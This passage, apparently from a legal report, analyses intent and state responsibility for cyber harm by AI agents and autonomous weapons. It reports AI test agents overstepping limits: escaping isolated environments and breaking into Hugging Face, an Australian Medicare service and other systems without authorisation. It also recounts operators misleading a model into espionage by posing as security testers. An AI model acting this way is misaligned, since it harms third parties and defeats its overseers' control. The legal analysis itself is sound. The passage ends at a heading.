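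### NotPetya: intent from design and spread

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that many companies in Ukraine used. It locked computers and demanded 300 dollars in bitcoin. Inside a company's network, it moved between machines by itself, using stolen passwords and leaked hacking tools. It crippled much of Ukraine's government and business, and also hit the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about 10 billion dollars.

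Analysts soon inferred that the ransom demand was a disguise. Victims were supposed to send the attackers a code from their screen to receive a key, but the code was random, so the attackers could not have used it to unlock anything. Attackers who want money can usually restore the files of victims who pay. The malware also entered through Ukrainian tax software, which suggested that the target was Ukrainian.

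In February 2018 the United Kingdom and the United States blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack, which Russia denied. The British statement said the attack posed as a criminal enterprise but "its purpose was principally to disrupt". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible. The governments published hardly any evidence for their conclusions. US prosecutors gave much more detail in October 2020, when they charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

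The evidence that NotPetya was meant to harm Ukraine is strong, but the evidence that it was meant to harm Maersk is less clear. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which describes a lower degree of fault than deliberately targeting Maersk. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, which Russian officers are unlikely to have wanted. So intent to spread the malware everywhere it went is not the only reasonable inference.

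But the designers had written code that spread automatically, and foreign companies with offices in Ukraine gave it obvious routes out of the country. Researchers at the security firm ESET also found that the back door in M.E.Doc collected official company registration numbers, which would have let the attackers identify whose networks they had entered. Someone who has that information and releases an uncontrolled worm at least takes a serious risk of harming foreign companies, and may be virtually certain that it will harm them. The code alone does not show which was true here, because that depends on what the designers expected.

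### When an agent chooses the steps

NotPetya followed rules its designers had written, so investigators could infer the designers' intent from those rules. That inference is harder when an AI agent decides what to do next.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls it the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation.

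The operators' purpose is still fairly easy to infer. They chose the organisations to target and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to attacking it. They also told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless, which suggests they knew what they were concealing.

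The individual steps are weaker evidence than they would be for human hackers. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, but two unrelated groups that use the same model may leave similar traces. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. If it had crashed a chemical plant's safety system while looking for documents, the crash would be little evidence of what the operators intended unless one of them had approved the command or foreseen the crash.

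An operator may also run many agents at once. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly 90 each on average. Investigators who traced an action to one account would still have to find out whether its owner knew about the action.

This shifts attention from the agent's techniques to its instructions. In the 2025 campaign, a private company had a record of the instructions because the operators used its service. That record is unusually direct evidence, but the company published few technical details for others to check. If the group had run an openly available model on its own machines, no outside company would have had the record.

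### The evidence in case B

The hospital's government can use the same reasoning to work out what to look for. The table applies to a case in which the state's own cyber command ran the agent.

| Evidence | Would suggest that officials intended or accepted the harm | Would suggest that they did not | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An order to disable every relay, whoever owned it | An order to leave third parties alone | Cyber command |
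| Permissions | Authority to run destructive commands abroad without approval | Technical limits that the agent found a way around | Cyber command |
| Test results | Trials in which the agent shut down innocent relays | Realistic trials with no such error | Cyber command, developer |
| Warnings | An engineer's memo that officials ignored | A warning that led to a correction | Cyber command, developer |
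| Logs | An operator saw that the server belonged to a hospital and approved the shutdown | The agent registered only a network address, and no one saw the command | Cyber command, perhaps a model provider; the hospital for its own servers |
| Conduct after discovery | The agent back at work unchanged, or deleted logs | A prompt shutdown, a call to the hospital and help with repairs | Both governments |

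These pieces of evidence are most useful together. An order to leave third parties alone looks sincere if engineers built the same limit into the agent's permissions. If they gave the agent unlimited access, the order may have been written mainly to create a favourable record. Logs may include the agent's written reasoning, though a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that shaped its behaviour.

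A government's conduct after it discovers the first outage must be interpreted carefully, because the intent behind that outage had to exist earlier. Silence is ambiguous, since a government may hide an embarrassing accident as eagerly as a deliberate attack. Restarting the agent unchanged is stronger evidence. Officials who do so after learning that it disabled a hospital know the risk, and if it disables a second one, they will find it hard to deny that they accepted that risk.

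### "The agent went rogue"

A government that says its agent went rogue may be making any of three separate claims: that the act was not the state's, that no official intended the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

The defence is a weak denial of attribution in case B, because the cyber command is an organ of the state and chose to run the agent. It can fully defeat a claim that depends on special intent or an intent to coerce, because it denies that intent. As an argument about foreseeability, it may affect responsibility for an unlawful use of force or support a plea of force majeure, but the government would have to explain what it had tested and what it had found.

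Investigators could test part of the account of what happened by rerunning the agent in a copy of the original network, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. If the agent shuts down the hospital in 40 of 100 runs, its design and instructions made the shutdown likely. If it never does so in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic used for the 300 engagements in case A.

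If a copy of the agent often repeats the failure in testing, officials could have discovered the problem beforehand, but this doesn't show that they did. A rare failure gives some support to the government's account, although an agent that handles hundreds of intrusions a year will produce rare failures too. The test is reliable only if investigators have the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same permissions, and the accused government may be the only one that has them.

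A government that wants the outage might make it deniable by giving the agent a vague goal and broad permissions, then calling the result a malfunction. A single incident of this kind can look exactly like carelessness. But if the agent disables five hospitals over a year, all in one rival country, and engineers never change it, a random fault is an unlikely explanation.

Most of the records that could refute the defence belong to the government that raises it. The ICJ faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania alone controlled the area, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, though that evidence still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, so the Court inferred that it knew about the mines. A government's control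 over an AI agent's logs seems a good reason to take the same approach.

It would not force the government to hand over the logs. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain itself refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. Some writers want to reverse the burden of proof in cyber cases, so that a state would have to show that it was not responsible for an operation that came from its infrastructure. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in current law.

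An accused government still takes a risk if it says nothing. According to Just Security, Myanmar had no legal duty to disprove genocidal intent, but it faced a tactical choice between explaining its conduct and leaving the Court more likely to infer that intent. Similarly, if a government claims that its AI agent malfunctioned but doesn't produce the logs, a court that follows Klamberg's method would look for evidence of the malfunction and find nothing beyond the government's own claim.

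The hospital's government might have more success seeking evidence from sources outside the suspected government. A developer may have kept the test results, and if the agent ran on a commercial model, the provider may have a record of the instructions. Some of these companies work under secrecy agreements with the suspected government. Companies also delete such records on a schedule, so a request to preserve them is urgent even before the hospital's government knows whom to accuse.

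## Harm by a private company's AI agent

In case C, where a company's test agent breaks into a foreign government's health portal, much of the evidence about intent is in the company's records. In 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its production systems to get them.

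Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it went public on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and admitted its involvement the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

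The breach that most resembles case C happened in June. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had difficulty finding them, it gained non-public access to Medicare's statistics service, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

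OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier tests, but did not notify Medicare until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). He made the breach public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised, saying it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

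OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organisations by Claude models, which had been told that their hacking exercises were simulated. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which it found in August and disclosed in September. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

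More cases followed in October. OpenAI disclosed a breach of another Australian agency, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of these cases involved US government agency websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

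Only some of these incidents concern international law. The most damaging intrusion, at Hugging Face, was largely a matter between two American companies, since Hugging Face is based in New York, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The Australian breaches crossed a border, as did an incident in the spring, mentioned by EJIL: Talk!, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents.

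### The crime of illegal access

Two treaties deal with hacking across borders. The Budapest Convention of 2001 is a Council of Europe treaty that the United States and Australia have both joined. The UN General Assembly adopted the broader UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Both treaties require the states that join to make certain conduct a crime in their own law, but neither punishes anyone directly. That conduct includes illegal access, which means entering all or part of a computer system "intentionally" and "without right".

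The second element is fairly clear for the Medicare service, where OpenAI accepts that the access should not have happened, but less clear for some of the other Australian sites. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how far the department had meant this information to be accessible. At a fourth agency, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public already.

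Intent is the harder element. The person who set the Medicare task wanted a statistic and, on OpenAI's account, did not intend a break-in. The engineers who ran ExploitGym wanted the models to hack, but only practice targets that they were entitled to attack. They intended access *with* right, so their intent does not cover Hugging Face. The case for intent would be even weaker against a member of the public who had put the question about skin medicines to a released model, since that user would probably know nothing about how the model behaves in tests.

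A manager who restarts a test after a warning is easier to blame. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents obtain forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the cybersecurity tests. Within days, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant the agents' earlier activity was. Perhaps nobody knew all the relevant facts, but someone who did could have acted with recklessness or dolus eventualis.

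Whether dolus eventualis is enough depends on the country, because the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. German criminal law generally counts it as intent, so a German prosecutor investigating the hijacked website would have an argument that might fail elsewhere. The prosecutor would still need to find a person who had foreseen that agents might enter outside systems and had accepted that risk. This is hard because OpenAI discovered many of its incidents only in retrospect.

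### American hacking law as an example

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also depends on intent. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act now that AI agents are testing this assumption. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would certainly have committed a crime. An agent, however, may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised.

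Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises an August 2026 federal appeals court ruling as meaning that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking statute, but the person behind it might. Legally, the person does the "accessing", and the difficulty is identifying that person. A court can therefore treat the agent's break-in as a human act, but the ruling does not establish intent. It would help most where a company sends an agent to a site on purpose. Wu describes such a case from March, in which a district court barred the company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers.

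Techdirt also doubts that the agents went "rogue", arguing that they did as they were asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. That overstates OpenAI's instructions. The models were told to solve exercises inside an isolated environment, and one agent's written reasoning described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". But there is some truth in the criticism. OpenAI found that during training, a model that contributed to the incident increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A developer that rewards persistence and sets tasks that may be impossible creates a risk of cheating. This is good evidence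 of carelessness, but carelessness is not enough for the offence of illegal access.

### What the treaties say about companies

A prosecutor who cannot find a guilty employee might try to charge the company. Both treaties require states to make companies liable, but the liability can be criminal, civil or administrative. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention applies when a person in a leading position commits an offence for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision by such a person makes it possible for someone under the company's authority to commit an offence.

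The provision on poor supervision requires a *natural person* to have committed the offence, so it does not cover case C, which it otherwise seems to fit. Command responsibility has the same problem, since a careless superior escapes liability because the machine below has committed no crime. The UN Convention refers more loosely to a company's "participation in the offences", but this still presupposes an offence.

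The treaties set a minimum, and states can go further. Australia's Criminal Code lets a court treat a company as having the required intent if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor could argue that a laboratory had such a culture if it repeatedly ran agents with weakened safeguards and reacted slowly to warnings. Even then, an employee, agent or officer of the company must have committed the physical act, and "agent" here means a legal person's representative, not software. The prosecutor would have to persuade the court that the employee who ran the test had caused the access, much as the American ruling suggests.

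Civil and administrative liability looks more promising because legislators can base it on negligence or a failure to report. Existing law may not give a clear answer here either. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) describes a debate in the United States over whether to use the hacking statute, consumer protection rules or new federal laws. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

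### The home state's duty of due diligence

The injured state may also try to hold the company's home state responsible. A private firm's conduct is not normally attributable to a state unless the state directed it or later adopted it. Attribution can therefore depend on who ran the test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July during a test run by a British government body. If a company had run the same test in its own laboratory, the attack would not normally have been attributable to any state.

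That leaves the home state's duty of due diligence, classically stated in the *Corfu Channel* case. The ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of the mines that damaged them, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. The Court based this on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

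Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is rightly cautious in saying that international law "arguably" requires a state to try to prevent or reduce the harm that AI agents developed on its territory cause abroad. The duty would cover harm from both misuse and malfunction.

Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation of this kind. The United Kingdom and Israel have expressed similar doubts, and New Zealand considers the matter unsettled. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept the duty. In 2015, UN experts included a version of the duty among their voluntary norms and wrote that states "should" follow it. Sceptics cite this as a sign that the duty is not yet law.

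So in the Medicare incident, the home state is one of the main sceptics. Australia cautiously takes the other side. Its published position is that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it. Read strictly, this might not cover case C. The rules between states generally do not bind a private company, so its agent's break-in is not an internationally wrongful act. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* avoids this problem by covering operations that would have been unlawful if the state itself had carried them out, provided the consequences for the other state are serious. Stolen credentials and aggregate statistics may well not be serious enough, but a hospital outage probably would be.

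If the duty does apply, whether the home state breached it depends on what the state knew, what it could do, and whether the steps it took were reasonable.

In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held that a state's control over territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what was happening there. The United States does not watch its companies' test servers as closely as Albania watched the Corfu Channel. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, what a state should have known also matters, but the state does not have to monitor all the networks on its territory. A government that asks its AI companies few questions may therefore have fewer obligations because it knows less.

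**Capacity.** The United States can do far more than most states because OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to its courts and regulators. A country whose only connection is that an agent relayed traffic through a rented server there might be able to do little more than disconnect the server. A government also cannot excuse its failure to act by arguing that its own law gave it no power. In 1862, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used to raid Union merchant ships. In 1872, an arbitral tribunal in Geneva held Britain responsible and rejected its argument that British law had given it insufficient means to stop the ship. The comparison is limited because Britain and the United States had agreed by treaty on the standard of diligence, and the American minister in London had warned Britain about the ship before it sailed.

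The reasonable steps a state takes have to fit the danger. Forkast describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs the Attorney General to prioritise crimes committed by misusing AI, including "employing" agents to access data unlawfully. The order shows some diligence, but it targets people who misuse agents and would not have stopped a model that broke into a portal while looking for a statistic.

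### How one incident makes the next foreseeable

Just Security notes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, which could exclude harm caused by an unpredictable agent. But what is foreseeable can change within a few months, as it did in 2026.

| Made public | What happened | What a careful government could expect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | OpenAI's test agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Agents in a hacking test may escape and attack an outside company |
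| 30 July | Anthropic reported three intrusions | The problem is not confined to one developer, and victims may not notice |
| Early September | OpenAI agents had taken over a German website | The harm can cross borders |
| 23 September | A model had entered the Medicare service | An ordinary research task can end in a break-in at a foreign government agency |
| 2 and 9 October | OpenAI disclosed another Australian breach, and Anthropic reported actions on US government sites | Such behaviour recurs, and the home state's own agencies are among those affected |

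The Medicare breach came before everything in the left-hand column. No incident public by June would have given the US government reason to expect it, so Australia has a weak claim that the United States should have prevented it. OpenAI knew more, since its staff had seen agents get forbidden internet access in May, but its knowledge was not the US government's. The May warning also did not quite fit this case, because it concerned agents that escaped from isolation, while the Medicare model was doing research on the open web.

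A similar breach in December would be different because the White House had by then received a briefing about agents on government websites, and OpenAI had warned publicly that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI had also shown that precautions were available. After the Hugging Face incident, it blocked live internet access in its research environments and gave the models cached web pages instead. It also said that its new monitoring would have caught the Australian activity. Once one developer has taken such precautions, a government will find it harder to explain why it did not ask the others to do the same.

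A good reply is that expecting some agent to break into something is much vaguer than knowing about a minefield in a particular strait. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* rejects a general duty to take preventive measures against cyber operations that nobody has yet identified. There is some support for the opposing view in the ICJ's 2007 judgment against Serbia, which held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But that duty comes from a treaty on the gravest of crimes, so the judgment is weak support for a duty to prevent a break-in at a statistics portal.

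The published incidents therefore seem to make it unreasonable for a home state to have no rules on isolating tests, keeping records and notifying foreign victims, but they do not show that the state should have foreseen any particular break-in. The duty to pass on a warning is especially easy to defend, because it takes little effort and was central to *Corfu Channel*. If a company tells its own government in August that its agent has entered a foreign health service, and the government says nothing until September, the government has actual knowledge and cannot use unpredictability as an excuse.

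### What the injured state may demand or do

The injured state can protest, ask for an explanation and question the company even if the home state has committed no breach. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). A week earlier, the company had promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Australia secured the appearance and the promises through political pressure, without proving anyone's intent.

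It could also exclude the company from government contracts or restrict its services, as long as no treaty forbids this. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful measures retorsion.

Australian courts can apply their own law to the break-in because the portal is in Australia. The Budapest Convention can help investigators gather evidence even if no one is ever convicted. A state that opens a criminal investigation can ask the other state to have computer data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, and then request the data through mutual legal assistance. Investigators do not need to prove intent before they ask, and the logs, warnings and internal messages they obtain might show whether anyone acted with intent. Extradition is less likely because the conduct normally has to be a crime in both countries.

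If the home state breached its duty of due diligence, the injured state can ask under the ILC Articles for an end to the breach, reparation, and assurances that the breach will not happen again. In case C, the assurances may be the most valuable of these. For example, the home state could commit to requiring companies to isolate their test agents and report intrusions promptly.

Compensation is harder to get, since the home state is responsible only for its own failure to take care, not for the break-in itself. Albania had to pay Britain about £844,000 because a warning could have saved the ships. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because it was not shown that Serbia's efforts would have averted it. Australia would likewise have to show that reasonable American rules would have kept the agent out of the portal.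 It could avoid arguing about care only under a rule of strict liability.

As a last resort, the injured state may take countermeasures. Australia might, for example, suspend a trade commitment that benefits American AI services. It would first have to call on the United States to comply and offer to negotiate, unless it needed to act urgently to protect its rights. The measure would have to be proportionate and could not involve force. The United States would reply that it owed no duty of due diligence. If that were right, the countermeasure would be unlawful.

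Hacking back is riskier still. Three weeks after its ships hit the mines, Britain swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the explosions. A state that entered an American company's servers to copy an agent's logs would face the same objection. It could argue necessity more strongly if the agent were still attacking a hospital and nobody in the United States would switch it off.

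Australia would also struggle to bring the dispute before a court. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the Budapest Convention sends disputes to the ICJ or to arbitration only if both states agree.

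## What states have written in the talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent more than a decade discussing rules for weapons like the munition in case A, but they have written no special rules for a company's agent that breaks into a foreign portal. The weapons talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

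According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 led the parties to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles from its work. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This rules out the machine as a defendant, but leaves open what a person must have intended or known before they can be held responsible.

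### From the rolling text to the 2026 elements

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains wording the group had provisionally agreed on. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final set of elements in its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

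EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out the final definition of an autonomous weapon system. It covers one weapon or several "operating together" with other technology, as long as the whole is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life as a result, while no human operator steps in. In December the group had instead required a "functionally integrated combination", and had added that a system could count even if an army used it without killing anyone. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, thinks the new wording may cover sensors that could feed data to a weapon, even if they don't.

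In a United Nations transcript of a meeting shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on a system's capability, not its purpose, and that the group had declined proposals based on purpose. A government therefore could not exclude a munition from the definition by saying that it was built only to destroy equipment.

The chair also explained that, under the definition, a system is still autonomous if personnel name a class of targets and the system determines which objects to select and engage. The munition in case A, which searches for enemy radars, fits this description. A defence lawyer might cite the chair's explanation to argue that the munition, not the commander, selected the bus. The prosecutor could answer with the group's statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

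### Aim, foresight and duties before the harm

The December text combines three ways of writing a rule, and each requires different proof.

| Type of rule | December 2025 text | What a claimant has to prove | Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban based on aim | No one may make civilians "the object of an attack" | That the attack was directed at civilians; lawyers dispute whether an honest mistake counts | Disputed, because the army was aiming at radars |
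| Ban based on foresight | No use of a system whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | That the users could not predict or contain what the system would do in that setting | Depends on the test data and the place |
| Duties before any harm | Human judgement and control, limits on time and area, legal review, training, a system for investigations | That the state left out a required step | Possible breach even if the munition never hits a bus |

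The ban based on aim repeats the principle of distinction, so the dispute between Gaeta and Pacholska over reasonable mistakes applies to it too. In September, states discussed a small improvement to the December wording, which referred to an attack "by LAWS" and so made the weapon sound like the attacker. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session, the United Kingdom supported "by means of" instead, which treats the weapon as a tool that a person uses to attack.

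Under the ban based on foresight, a claimant need not prove that anyone wanted to harm civilians. Suppose the army in case A installs new recognition software and sends the munition over a city without testing it there. If nobody can tell what it will attack, its use is unlawful from launch, even if every officer hopes it will hit only radars. The claimant would look for test reports and the mission order, and would not need a message showing intent to harm civilians.

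Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects an army cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists a similar point among the possible areas of consensus at an earlier stage of the talks. The December text puts more emphasis on whether the user can anticipate the effects, the requirement a learning system is most likely to fail.

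It is less clear how the ban applies to a munition with a known error rate. An army that has measured the rate at 1 per cent can anticipate roughly how often the munition will go wrong, though not when. Whether it can also limit the effects depends on the setting, for example on how close the radars are to a bus route. The text does not specify an acceptable error rate, so well-documented tests could help the army defend a weapon it knows will sometimes hit the wrong thing.

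A court would also have to decide whether to judge foresight with hindsight or by what the user expected before the strike. If it used hindsight, every surprising strike would show that someone failed to anticipate the weapon's effects, and the ban would come close to strict liability. Singapore rejected hindsight in the debate on human control, saying that the legal test depends on what users expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction. This seems the better reading, because the ban refers to what IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". But an army that tested its system well may then escape responsibility, as it may under Buchan's test for the ban on force.

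Duties that apply before any harm are the easiest to check. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems wanted states to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a system may carry out by itself. A system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. If the army sets a limit of 30 minutes and the munition is still searching after three hours, the launch record proves that it exceeded the limit, regardless of what the operator intended.

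A limit on the number of engagements would clearly be useful in case A. Ten engagements carry about a 10 per cent chance of at least one misidentification, compared with 95 per cent for 300. If the commander authorises 30 batches of ten, the total risk is the same, but someone has to look at the results 30 times. A commander who sees that the munition keeps attacking buses can no longer claim ignorance when authorising the next batch.

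Breaching these duties still requires a kind of fault. An army that tests its munition carefully, keeps it within its limits and trains its staff has breached none of them, even if the munition destroys a bus.

### "Must" and "should"

A state faces legal consequences for breaching a duty only if that duty binds it. The verbs in the expert group's report indicate which duties states were willing to describe as law, although the report is not a treaty.

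| Subject | Verb in December 2025 | Debate or change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of systems with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | "prohibited" | The ban was still in the draft at the final session |
| Human judgement and control | "needed" | The phrase became "control and human judgement" |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | "should" | The number of engagements was missing from a draft in the final session, and several states asked for it back |
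| Legal review | "should" | "Must", within each state's existing obligations |
| Testing and training | "should" | States disagreed about how realistic the tests have to be |
| Measures against biased data | "should" | Ukraine asked for "must" |
| Individual accountability and investigation of incidents | "must" | Ukraine defended the duty to investigate as existing customary law |

In a legal review, a state that plans to adopt a weapon checks whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires this, as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out when it asked for a firmer verb. The change to "must" looks like progress, but just before the adoption Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated its understanding that the "must" paragraphs only restate duties a state already has. According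 to the United Nations transcript, it added that accepting the paragraphs did not mean accepting them as customary law.

Turkey read the provisions with strong verbs as adding nothing new, and the new provisions, which use weak verbs, as binding nobody. On that reading, neither kind gives much help to the hospital or bus company that suffers the harm. Canada similarly did not regard the measures for exercising control as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

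Practical disputes were often about a single adjective. In December the group wanted states to review changes to an existing system that had a "significant" impact on how it finds and engages targets. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted to delete the word. In September the draft had "substantial", and the United Kingdom preferred "material", a term that weapons reviewers already use. For a system that learns or receives frequent updates, the adjective determines how often the army has to repeat the review. If nobody reviews an update that changes how the munition in case A recognises vehicles, a state with a duty to review could be in breach, even if the programmers meant to make the weapon safer.

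### Human judgement and control

The December text required human judgement and control to be "context-appropriate". By the final session, the dispute was about the word order of "human judgement and control". The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Israel's objection that the phrase suggests continuous human control over a running system. Israel preferred "control and human judgement", because people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters or activate it. The United Kingdom supported the change. Greece and Canada preferred the old phrase but were willing to accept the new one.

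Ireland proposed that humans keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where an incoming threat may leave only seconds to respond. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, took a position between these two, arguing that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its *effects* in a particular attack.

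The ICRC's version, control over effects, suits an inquiry that cannot prove intent. The operator in case A may have had no way to stop the munition after launch. The army would then fail a test of direct control, however empty the area was. Under a test of control over effects, the investigator asks where the army sent the munition, for how long, and what it knew about traffic there. But a state can describe almost any earlier decision as control. Bangladesh warned that human involvement could become merely remote or procedural, a reasonable worry when a commander approves an operation months before the harm.

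Panama gave another reason for keeping humans in control, which was to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. Control can help an investigator identify the people involved, but it does not establish their intent, since an operator can have full control of a weapon and still make an honest mistake.

### Who remains responsible

The December text's accountability passages develop the 2019 principle. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must also ensure individual accountability, including by operating the systems within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

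Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes the statement about machines. The statement prevents a government from blaming its software when it answers a complaint. But the fact that a machine cannot be guilty does not mean that a human always is. The commander in case A is responsible for the decision to launch at a radar, and that decision may have been lawful. The passage leaves open whether the commander is also responsible for what happened to the bus.

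The chain of command ensures that investigators can find who authorised the system and who supervised it, but it does not change the criminal doctrine of command responsibility, which still requires a crime by a subordinate. "Individual accountability" can also mean discipline or dismissal, as well as criminal punishment. The group tied it to states' existing obligations under international humanitarian law and did not add a mental element of its own.

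The duty to investigate may be more useful to victims. Under the December text, states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may violate IHL, report them and respond. An army that destroys a bus and never examines the munition's records would breach this duty even if the strike was lawful. In September, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a further sentence, under which states should keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a system did. Without such logs, an investigation could easily fail to establish what happened. One weakness is that the mechanisms are internal, so the army would be investigating itself.

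### The phrase "unintended engagements"

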